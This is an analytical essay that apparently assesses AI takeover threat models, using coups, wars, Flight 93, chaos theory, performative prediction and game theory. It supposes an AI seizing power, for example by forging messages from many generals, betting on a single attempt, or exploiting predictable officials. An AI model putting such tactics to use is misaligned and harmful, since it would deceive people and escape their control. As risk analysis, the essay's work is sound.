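The futures traders apparently noticed LTCM's broker preparing to buy, according to an analysis that MacKenzie describes. They were already watching the market, had money at stake and needed nobody's permission to act. An investor who reads about a new predictor reacts more slowly, because they have to believe it, build a strategy around it and persuade other people to fund it. A plan that finished within a day would be over before most of these slower reactions began. But traders would still react in time, as would a bank's fraud team that can freeze an account as soon as a payment looks wrong.

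Haste can also provoke the reaction it is meant to avoid. LTCM might have sold its positions quietly over a year, but it had only weeks, and selling that much so quickly would have moved prices against it. Lucas also warned against relying on behaviour always changing slowly. If a government announces that a tax rise is temporary, people will adjust their spending at once. A planner in a hurry also has no time to correct its initial predictions of how people will react.

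Unlike an auction, which ends with the last bid because courts will enforce the result, a takeover would be complete only when people could no longer reverse it. If an AI system could seize a country's computers in an afternoon but needed human staff to run the power stations for another two years, even people who react as slowly as readers of finance journals would have time to respond.

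## What wars and coups show about surprise

Few of the bidders and hospital managers who upset official plans wanted the whole plan to fail, but opponents in a war or a coup do. They employ staff to work out what the attacker intends, and they will kill to stop it. Even so, their reaction is not always enough to defeat an untested plan. One such plan defeated France in 1940, and about half of all recorded coup attempts have succeeded.

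### The German attack through the Ardennes

France spent much of the 1930s building the Maginot Line to hold off a sudden German attack while the army moved up. The line was thin opposite the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg. French commanders knew that an army could get through the forest, but according to Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, they expected the crossing to take at least three days and more probably a week, which would give them time to send reinforcements. They also assumed that the Germans would stop at the River Meuse, beyond the forest, and wait for their heavy artillery.

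Some people in France saw the danger in advance. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the French Second Army in a war, ran a map exercise of a German attack and concluded that the Germans could reach the Meuse in 60 hours and that the French could not hold the sector. Other generals thought him too pessimistic. In March 1940 the politician Pierre Taittinger visited Sedan, where the Germans later crossed the river, and warned the war minister that its defences were "rudimentary, not to say embryonic", as Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* recounts.

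Germany's generals had doubts too. *The Fall of France*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser as saying that their first three drafts put the main attack in Belgium, where the French expected it. Erich von Manstein, a staff officer, proposed attacking through the Ardennes instead, and Hitler adopted the idea in February 1940. Fedor von Bock, who commanded the forces further north, complained that the plan relied on the French watching idly while German columns drove past the end of the Maginot Line. Heinz Guderian, a tank general, wanted to cross the Meuse on the fifth day, but the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, at first thought a proper attack would take nine or ten days to prepare.

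The Germans could not test the plan on the French, but they rehearsed parts of it in map exercises. An intelligence officer, Ulrich Liss, played the French high command. He sent his best troops into Belgium and responded slowly in the Ardennes, roughly as the real commanders did in May. This was a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, and it was good enough because the plan did not depend on what any particular French officer would do.

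The physical parts of the plan were easier to practise. About 80 German soldiers trained for six months to land gliders on top of the Belgian fort Eben-Emael and break open its guns with a new type of explosive charge. The Belgians knew nothing of the training. The soldiers put most of the guns out of action soon after landing on 10 May, and the garrison surrendered the next day.

The main attack still nearly went wrong. The leading tank force had to move about 41,000 vehicles through the forest on only four roads, which caused enormous traffic jams. Allied bombers could have done great damage to these queues. Pilots reported seeing columns in the forest, but their headquarters still believed the main attack was in Belgium. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* notes that armies often select intelligence that supports what they already think. The Germans reached the Meuse after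 about 57 hours, three fewer than Prételat had predicted. They crossed it on the fourth day, using dive bombers in place of the heavy artillery.

The French could still have responded. RallyPoint's *Dark Days of Spring* describes General Georges sitting with his head in his hands after two divisions had fled under bombing. A colleague showed him on the map that three armoured divisions were intact and could attack the German bridgehead. But much of the army's mobile reserve had gone north, and French officers were used to waiting for detailed orders. Officers near Sedan spent the night arranging a counter-attack, and German tanks were across the river by the time it began the next morning. A general ordered to attack with an armoured division that afternoon spread its tanks along the front instead. The Germans reached the Channel on 20 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

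A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says the French expected the Germans to advance more slowly, and their own army to respond faster, than either did. A reply that took a week would have been quick enough against an attack that took ten days. In December 1944 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes again and surprised the Allies again. This time the American commander, Dwight Eisenhower, sent two armoured divisions on the first evening, and the Germans never crossed the Meuse. The Allies also had far more aircraft and fuel, so their quick reply was not the only reason they won. Still, the German defeat shows that surprise in the Ardennes was not enough on its own, despite the success of 1940.

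### Three days in Moscow

The men who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 already ran much of it. They included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the chairman of the KGB and the commander of the land forces, according to Watkins's *Why the Attempted Coup d'État in the Soviet Union in 1991 Failed*. They wanted to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would give the Soviet republics more power. On 18 August they confined him to his holiday home in Crimea and cut off his telephones. The next morning they sent tanks into Moscow.

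The plotters had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, although KGB commandos were waiting near his country house. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for resistance. State television showed the scene that evening. A major in one of the tank divisions moved several of his tanks to defend the parliament.

On 20 August the plotters prepared to storm the building. Officers in Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, objected. Boris Gromov, the deputy interior minister, held back his troops, and Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, was in contact with Yeltsin's side. Watkins describes the plotters as willing to see violence but unwilling to order it. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night, and in the morning the defence minister withdrew the army.

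Earlier operations had made officers wary. In January, Soviet troops had killed more than a dozen people while seizing the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, and Gorbachev had denied ordering the attack. Alpha had taken part. Its officers could therefore expect to take the blame for any bloodshed in Moscow. The troops in Vilnius had captured the tower, but the operation made soldiers less willing to do something similar again. (Much of what historians know about the refusals comes from the officers themselves, who had every reason to exaggerate them once the coup had failed.)

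The plotters wanted to save the Soviet Union, but their failed coup set off changes that led directly to its breakup that December, according to *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics*.

Yeltsin's supporters could not have defeated the Soviet army. They won because the coup plotters needed many people to carry out orders, and enough of them delayed or refused. Plotters who could send armed machines to the parliament would have had less to fear from hesitant soldiers. But they would still have needed people elsewhere, such as at the television studio, where staff chose to broadcast Yeltsin's speech.

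### Why officers wait for one another

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how coups succeed in a way that fits these events. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by acting as the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. War on the Rocks reports that Singh rejects other scholars' comparisons of coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, and to elections, in which officers support the side they prefer.

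A simple version of the game shows why an officer's own opinions may matter little. Suppose an officer loses *c* if he joins a coup that fails and *d* if he opposes one that succeeds. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, his expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c* from joining and *pd* from opposing. He should therefore join when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *d*)

If the two punishments are equally bad, he joins once he thinks success is more likely than not. If the government shoots traitors while the plotters would only dismiss their opponents, *c* is much larger than *d*, and he needs to be nearly certain of success. His estimate of *p* depends mostly on what he thinks the other officers will do, and theirs depends partly on what they think he will do, so the same officers, with the same opinions, might all join one day and all refuse another.

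The outcome can also be very hard to predict from facts about individuals. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, ten commanders are deciding whether to join a coup. One will join unprompted, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a commander who waits for nine. All ten will join. But if the commander who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, nobody follows the first commander and the coup collapses. A planner who had judged nine of the ten perfectly, and been slightly wrong about the other, would have forecast unanimous support.

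A planner can try to change what the officers expect of one another instead of predicting it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* says that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A general who hears a plotter claim on national radio that the coup is winning also learns that every other general has heard the claim, which he wouldn't learn from a phone call. This is one reason plotters seize broadcasting stations. Singh found that coups succeeded much more often when the plotters appeared to be in control and made their victory look inevitable. The Moscow plotters did this badly. The vice president's hands shook at their televised press conference, and the evening news showed their main opponent standing on a tank.

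The correlation is hard to interpret, because plotters who are winning for other reasons will also find it easier to look in control. But if Singh is right, an AI system might exploit this weakness by forging messages from many generals at once, making a coup look complete before it had started, much as the rumour in Merton's story ruined a healthy bank. This would work less well on officers who expected forgeries and waited to hear from someone they knew in person.

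### What the record of coups leaves out

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by the military or other members of the state to remove the country's leader. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a limit they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 attempt in Moscow counts as a failure. Of the 457 attempts in their data, 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

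Taylor's *Map* (2016) put the total at about 475 by July 2016. After adding an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their data, Powell and Thyne announced that substantial revisions would follow, so the exact figures may change. Singh's list has more attempts over a shorter period, which suggests that the count also depends on how an attempt is defined.

All of these counts miss plots that nobody carried out. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because newspapers often overlook them and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. In earlier lists of coups, they found 167 events in which nobody had openly challenged the leader, most of them plots or rumours. If all 167 had been real plots and were counted as failures, the success rate would fall from 50% to about 36%. The Cline Center for Advanced Social Research does record conspiracies that governments stopped,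 but no list can include plots whose members gave up without anyone finding out.

We should count abandoned plots if we want to know how often people who would like to seize power manage it, but not if we want to know how often an attempt succeeds once it starts. With abandoned plots included, the true success rate must be well below half. An AI system could also wait for a good moment, so its chances might be closer to those of the plotters who went ahead.

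But many of those plotters had more experience to draw on than anyone attempting an unprecedented plan would have. Lawfare reports Singh's finding that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. Bolivia had 23 between 1950 and 1984. A Bolivian colonel in 1980 could remember several coups and might have taken part in one, so he had a fair idea of how his fellow officers would respond. He was also trying to replace the head of a state that would otherwise go on working as before. Holding power for a week in one country is much easier than taking lasting control of the world.

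### What the passengers on Flight 93 learned

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners to crash them into buildings. They had prepared by taking ordinary flights across the United States and watching the crews, and nobody recognised these trips as rehearsals. They could also rely on how people usually behaved in a hijacking. Airlines trained crews to cooperate, because earlier hijackers had generally wanted to land and negotiate.

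The planners of the September 11 attacks had chosen flights scheduled to leave at almost the same time. But United Flight 93 took off from Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late, and the first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center four minutes later. At 9:24 a United dispatcher sent the pilots a warning about cockpit intruders. The captain asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28, before the pilots had acted on it.

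Passengers and crew then telephoned relatives and colleagues on the ground, who told them about the other crashes. They realised their own hijackers were probably not going to land. Several callers said the passengers were planning to fight back, and one said they had taken a vote. The passengers rushed the cockpit at 9:57. Six minutes later the hijackers, still at the controls, flew the aircraft into a field in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. All 44 people on board died.

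The passengers on United Flight 93 began to fight back 71 minutes after the first crash and 29 minutes after their own flight was hijacked. They needed no new equipment or training, and no government told them what to do. They learned from news of the earlier crashes that obeying was more dangerous than fighting. But a passenger on the aircraft that hit the Pentagon also heard that news, and there is no evidence that anyone on board tried to retake the cockpit.

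Passengers' new readiness to resist lasted. That December, a man on a flight from Paris to Miami tried to light a bomb in his shoe, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Three of the four aircraft hijacked on September 11 had reached their targets, so the plan had largely succeeded before people understood it. But it relied on passengers not knowing what the hijackers intended, and by ten o'clock that morning the hijackers could no longer count on that. An attacker who needs several groups of people to stay passive has to finish with all of them before any group can warn the others.

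### Making fewer mistakes than the other side

The German plan of 1940 succeeded despite traffic jams and the doubts of Germany's own generals, because the French made worse mistakes. To win a war, you only need to "botch it less than the other guy", as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put it. This standard is relative, as it is in chess, where Stockfish only has to play better than its opponent.

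Untested plans often succeed in conflict because when two armies fight a war that one of them wins, one side's plan works, even if both plans are new and bad. Across all such wars, exactly half of the plans succeed. By contrast, every new rocket in a given year could blow up. It is therefore not surprising that history contains many bold plans that worked the first time against people trying to stop them.

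One reply to the comment points out that the weaker of two intelligent players also has a better chance in a single game than in a best-of-five match, which moves the odds further from 50%. If the stronger player wins each game with probability 0.6, that player wins a best-of-five match 68% of the time and a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time. An AI system weaker than its opponents might therefore prefer to risk everything on one attempt, while a stronger one would do better with many small contests, if it could survive losing some of them.

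Coups succeed about half the time, which is far from reliable. New rockets fail on their first flight nearly as often as coups do, but they seldom fail after a few flights. Plotters have had decades of earlier coups to learn from, but governments have studied them too. A ruler who has survived one attempt may split the army into rival forces, or move officers around before they can form alliances. Because both sides improve with practice, the attacker need not become more reliable.

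A plan is also less likely to succeed if it requires winning several contests. An attacker with an even chance in each of five independent contests would win all five about 3% of the time. In practice the contests would affect one another. An early victory might bring weapons and allies that made the next contest easier, or it might alert everyone else, as when the passengers on Flight 93 learned of the earlier crashes.

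A system that was much cleverer than its opponents might succeed far more than half the time. Coups and wars are contests between human beings, so we can learn little from them about how much a very large lead in ability would help. But such a lead is hard to measure before the fighting starts. Shortly before the Second World War, Time's *FRANCE* reported almost unanimous agreement that the French army was "the world's finest military machine", but the Germans defeated it in six weeks.

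## How far prediction can go in principle

Generals and coup plotters usually have to predict what people about as clever as themselves will do, and they often get it wrong. A far more capable system would make fewer mistakes, but there may be a limit to how few. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. It could work out the whole future from them, so it would not need to rehearse a plan.

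Real forecasters fall short of Laplace's for three separate reasons, which people often confuse. Suppose someone wrongly predicts which way a guard will walk at midnight. A tiny difference earlier in the evening may have grown until it changed his route, in which case more precise measurements would have helped a little. He may have heard the prediction and gone the other way, in which case the forecaster needed to know how he responds to predictions. Or he may have tossed a coin, in which case nothing would have helped except seeing how it landed.

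### Errors that multiply

In a chaotic system, a small error multiplies by roughly the same factor at each step. If the error starts at *δ* and multiplies by *k* each time, it reaches *δkⁿ* after *n* steps. The forecast becomes useless when the error grows to some size *w* that matters, which happens after

*n* = log(*w*/*δ*) / log *k*

steps. Precision enters this formula only through a logarithm, so enormous improvements in measurement extend the forecast by very little.

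In pinball, an error in the ball's predicted position grows about fivefold with each bounce. A forecaster who measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre will be wrong by the ball's width after three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, adds about 8.6 bounces (log(1,000,000)/log 5). Another millionfold improvement would in theory add as many again, but at that scale heat keeps the atoms in the ball and the discs moving, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know an object's position and speed together.

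Heninger and Johnson list other sources of error besides measurement, including rounding in the calculation, theories that are only approximately right and outside forces the forecaster left out. These errors grow too, so someone who measured the ball perfectly would still eventually mispredict its path if their model of the table ignored a slight tilt. Laplace's intelligence avoids these errors because it knows everything exactly, but approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present isn't enough to predict its distant future even approximately.

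Whether chaos spoils a plan depends on how fast errors grow compared with how long the plan takes. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but an error in them takes about five million years to become 2.7 times as large, so astronomers can ignore that growth when they predict next century's eclipses. Nobody has measured the equivalent rate for an army or a government department. If such organisations are chaotic, the formula implies that extra precision would make them predictable for only slightly longer, but we can't use it to work out whether their behaviour is predictable for an hour or a year.

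A detailed forecast for too distant a date can be less accurate than guessing the average, so a planner needs to know when to stop trusting its own simulations. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. If the temperature on a given date varies from year to year with variance *σ*², always forecasting the average gives a mean squared error of *σ*². A simulation that has lost all connection with the real weather still produces realistic temperatures, which also have variance *σ*², so the two variances add to give a mean squared error of 2*σ*².

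Averages are often predictable even when details are not. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but someone who has watched thousands of games can say how long a ball usually lasts.

Even averages can fail. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics drift unpredictably, and others that can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. The ten commanders deciding whether to join a coup show why an average can be useless when there are two such patterns, although they were not a chaotic system. Either all ten joined or only one did. A forecaster who thought these outcomes equally likely would expect an average of 5.5 commanders to join, which could never happen.

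This limit applies to any intelligence, because thinking harder does not change how fast errors in predicting a system grow. A forecaster can get around the limit by observing the system again. Someone who sees the ball after every bounce never has to predict more than one bounce ahead, but a planner can do this only if its plan leaves time to observe and respond.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the correct forecast

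Prediction would face another problem even if errors never grew. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to this thesis.

Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent, and sees his enemy Professor Moriarty reach the platform too late to board. He expects Moriarty to hire a special train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and Moriarty's train goes past. But if Moriarty were as clever as Holmes, he would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury too. Holmes, foreseeing that, should have stayed on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern thought that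 no amount of knowledge could end this chain of reasoning, and that one of them would have to choose arbitrarily.

In 1954 two papers showed that a public forecast can escape this regress. One was Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the other was Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that turnout in an election will be 30% plus 0.4 times whatever turnout a trusted pollster forecasts, because people are keener to vote when they expect others to. The correct forecast *f* then has to satisfy

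*f* = 30 + 0.4*f*

which gives *f* = 50. If the pollster announces 50%, then 50% of people will vote. Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point*, because the rule returns it unchanged.

The 1954 papers used a theorem in topology to prove that a fixed point exists under fairly general conditions. For a single percentage, such as turnout, a graph can show why. The graph plots turnout against forecast, both from 0 to 100, and the two are equal along its diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because turnout cannot be below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because turnout cannot exceed 100. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

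The proof does not tell the pollster where the fixed point is. Compare three pollsters who all know that 30% of people would vote anyway:

| What the pollster believes | Forecast | Actual turnout | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast has an effect of 0.4 (correct) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The forecast has no effect | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| The forecast has an effect of 0.6 | 75% | 60% | 15 |

Accounting for people's reactions can be worse than ignoring them if the predictor misjudges how people will react. The pollster who accounted for the reaction but overestimated it did worse than the one who ignored it.

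The pollster who ignores the reaction can still approach the right answer by using each result as the next forecast. After 30%, the forecasts would be 42%, 46.8%, 48.7% and 49.5%. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will reach it after enough wrong ones. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misread their theorem as describing such a process, and called his mistake "admittedly tempting".

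Catching up can also be slow. If the pollster instead forecasts the average of all past turnouts, the fifth forecast will be 46.2%, still almost four points too low. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) explains that people who learn from past prices in this way can be shown to reach correct expectations only under certain conditions, and only in the long run. In a complex environment that keeps changing, they may never do so.

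Sometimes no public forecast can be correct. Suppose a security team disconnects a server whenever a public forecast puts the chance of a break-in at 50% or more, and intruders are certain to succeed if the server stays connected. A forecast of 50% or more prevents the break-in, so it is far too high, and any lower forecast is far too low. The actual chance drops from 100% to zero when the forecast reaches 50%, so the two are never equal. Such jumps are common, because doctors, teachers and officials often act only when a risk passes some threshold. Even if reactions change smoothly with the forecast, a correct forecast may not exist in more complicated settings. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that even in an otherwise well-behaved model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

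Perdomo shows that forecasters can deal with the jumps by choosing among forecasts at random. For the server, they could announce 49% half the time and 50% the other half. The server would then suffer a break-in about half the time, so the average forecast would be about right. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn to be correct in roughly this sense, however people react, and that the error falls with the square root of the number of rounds.

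But a forecast can be correct on average and still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Mixing forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above 50% makes them right on average, but leaves the event as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster who announced 0% instead would be wrong only once in a hundred times, because the announcement would make the event rare.

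The same mathematics applies to a takeover planner, with actions in place of forecasts. The planner would also care more about the outcome than about being right. An official who knew the true effect was 0.4 and wanted a turnout of 60% could get it by deliberately announcing 75%.

### Learning how people respond

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in systems that learn from data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* if they influence what they predict. Its example is a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

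Perdomo and colleagues write *θ* for the numbers that define a predictor, such as how much weight the bank gives to income, and *D*(*θ*) for the data that people produce once the bank uses that predictor. *D* is a response map in which the action is the choice of predictor. They generally assume that the bank does not know *D* and can only try a predictor and see what happens.

Stability and optimality are the same goal when predictions have no influence on the data, but they can differ when predictions do. A predictor is *stable* if no other predictor would do better on the data that result from using it, so retraining it on those data would not improve it. A predictor is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each predictor is judged on the data that would result from its own use.

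One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point on the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast, which minimizes mean squared error, is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes heads more likely, so the coin becomes easier to predict, and the error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. A forecaster who only corrected errors would stop at 75%.

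Many companies respond to changes in their data by retraining again and again. They use a predictor, collect the new data, fit another predictor to them and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable predictor if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

where *ε* measures how far the data move when the predictor changes by one unit, *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* measures how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the predictor change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable predictor by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the turnout example, *β* and *γ* are equal if we measure error by its square, and *ε* is 0.4. The forecasts are therefore 20 points away from the answer, then 8, then 3.2.

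If people react too strongly, retraining can make things worse. Suppose that high forecasts put people off voting, because they think their votes won't matter, and that near 50% turnout is 110 − 1.2*f*, where *f* is the forecast. The correct forecast is still 50%. But if a pollster starts with a forecast of 40%, turnout is 62%. A forecast of 62% then produces a turnout of 35.6%, and a forecast of 35.6% produces 67.3%, so each correction leads to a larger error.

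*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, describes many extensions of the convergence result, all of which assume that people's reactions are well behaved in some way. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when reactions are slightly too strong, finding a stable predictor can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists doubt that any fast method for that exists. This is a worst case, though, and real people may react in simpler ways.

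Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several predictors. Their method works however people react, provided that the measure of error has a suitable shape. It needs roughly *d* log(1/*a*) launches of a new predictor, where *d* is the number of adjustable numbers in the predictor and *a* is the accepted error. With 100 adjustable numbers and an accepted error of 0.001, that is about 690 launches, ignoring constant factors. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when high accuracy is required, no method that starts without knowing the response map can do much better in the worst case.

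Farina and Perdomo count launches because launches are often scarcer than data. They note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Collecting more data from one launch cannot replace launching another model, because the extra data shows only how people respond to the predictor already in use.

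All these methods learn by trying, so none of them would help a planner with only one attempt. It would need the response map before it started. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, because the lower bound applies to a learner who begins in ignorance, and a system that already understood people well could begin with a good guess. A planner that knows the general form of the map can also learn a lot from even a little practice. The pollster who believed the effect was 0.6 would need one election to work out the true figure, but only one, because a forecast of 75% raised turnout by 30 points, and 30/75 is 0.4.

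Better data could in principle remove all of a planner's ignorance about how people will respond, though not the limits that chaos sets on prediction. However, data about the right situation is hard to get. By Lucas's argument, even millions of ordinary conversations would teach a system little about how people would respond to an attempt to seize power.

Observational data about people are also hard to interpret. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines whether prices in election betting markets influence the elections. A forecast could make itself wrong by making the favourite's supporters complacent or by rousing the other side. But donors, journalists and campaigners react to polls, debates and news reports at the same time as they react to prices. To isolate the effect of prices, researchers would need events that moved prices without changing anything else, or statistical methods that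 nobody has yet developed for this purpose. A more intelligent analyst would have the same problem, although a system that could run small experiments on people would not have to wait for such an event.

The standard theory also makes an assumption that favours the forecaster. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a predictor produces the same data whenever it is used, so trying it once does not change how people will respond to it next time. This is reasonable when a bank adjusts its credit scores, but not when people have just discovered an attempted takeover. In that case, even repeated attempts might not converge.

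### Opponents who toss a coin

A forecaster who knew the response map perfectly could still lose to someone who acted at random. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One player, the guesser, wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the other player decides by tossing a fair coin. If the guesser picks heads with probability *q*, the chance of winning is

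*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½

whatever *q* is. Choosing among moves at random with set probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. It works even if the guesser knows about the coin, has watched every earlier toss and understands the other player's mind completely, because the mind does not make the choice. The guesser can do better only by finding out how the coin landed.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann used this idea to solve the problem of Holmes and Moriarty in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They gave each outcome an invented value for Moriarty and the negative of that value for Holmes.

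| | Holmes stays on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Holmes stays on to Dover with probability *h*. Moriarty can expect 100*h* if he goes to Dover and 100(1 − *h*) − 50*h* if he stops at Canterbury. These are equal when *h* = 0.4, so if Holmes stays on 40% of the time, Moriarty gains nothing by choosing one station over the other. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time. Morgenstern was right that knowledge alone could not settle the matter, but the endless chain of guesses stops when both men choose at random with these probabilities, because each could learn the other's probabilities and have no reason to change his own.

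Holmes would still be caught 48% of the time (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4). Randomising limits what an opponent can gain from prediction but does not protect against other advantages. If Moriarty had sent an accomplice to Canterbury and gone to Dover himself, he would have caught Holmes without predicting anything.

Mixed strategies give the best protection when an attacker has to guess correctly several times. Someone whose plan depended on correctly guessing ten fair coin tosses would succeed about once in a thousand tries, and greater intelligence would not improve those odds. Some organisations already use this principle. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a computer program to help choose, partly at random, where to put vehicle checkpoints.

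Most people are bad at randomizing in their heads. When asked to make up a series of coin tosses, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, engineers at Bell Labs, built simple machines that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in a person's choices, and the machines usually won. Better data help a predictor against habits like these, because the limit of winning half the time on average applies only when the choices are random.

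The advantage may still be too small for a plan with many steps. If someone switches 60% of the time, a guesser who always bets on a switch will win 60% of the rounds. That is worth a great deal to a gambler who can play a thousand times, but a planner who needs five correct guesses in a row will succeed only about 8% of the time, compared with 3% against a fair coin. Such a plan would be safe only if people were much more predictable than this, as many are in everyday life.

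The larger problem for defenders is that people rarely know they are in a game. Holmes thought about Moriarty's next move because he had seen Moriarty on the platform. A clerk who approves invoices has no such warning. Her employer, customers and colleagues all rely on her to apply the same rules every time. An attacker who studied her work could predict her decisions very accurately without breaking any mathematical limit, because she would have no reason to make them at random.

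Once defenders know that they have an opponent, they can let dice or a computer choose for them. A computer is less safe if the attacker has broken into it, since many programs produce their random numbers from a formula that an intruder could copy. Even alert defenders would also have to leave much of what they do predictable. A bank can inspect its accounts at random times, for example, but it cannot decide at random whether to honour a customer's cheque.

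## How well AI systems now predict and influence people

A clerk who applies the same rules every day is easy to predict. Only tests can show whether machines can predict people who don't follow fixed rules, and machines predicted poorly in the largest early test. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams then predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family would face eviction.

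*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the results as R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They traced errors to events after the last survey and to things the survey did not cover. This was Hayek's problem of missing facts, which a better algorithm could not have solved. Richer records do help predict some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues used Danish registers covering about six million people to predict early deaths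 better than life tables did.

### Games of bluff and negotiation

Machines had more success against people in games. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described Pluribus, a poker program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself for eight days, without records of human play. It mixed its moves at random and did not adapt to its opponents' habits, so it won without predicting any of them individually.

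Cicero, which researchers at Meta described in 2022, also had to talk to people. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and often betray them. Cicero learned from records of about 40,000 games, including the players' messages. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

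Cicero's success at Diplomacy seems to have come more from strategy than from negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested it against people in about two dozen more games and found that it was better than they were at strategy but worse at persuading and deceiving. Like chess, Diplomacy has a fixed list of legal moves, and a program can practise it as often as its developers like.

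### Simulating the people in an experiment

Language models have since made it possible to predict people's answers without fixed rules. A researcher describes an experiment to the model, asks it to answer as a particular kind of person, and repeats this for many invented participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tried this on 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 American participants. In their 2024 preprint, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were still unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so the accuracy did not come just from memorized answers. GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

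*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was more reliable than human experts in many cases. The review also reports that models can predict the results of economic field experiments, but with blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved. The gap on social norms is serious because anyone trying to predict how officials will treat an unusual order would need to understand the norms of their office.

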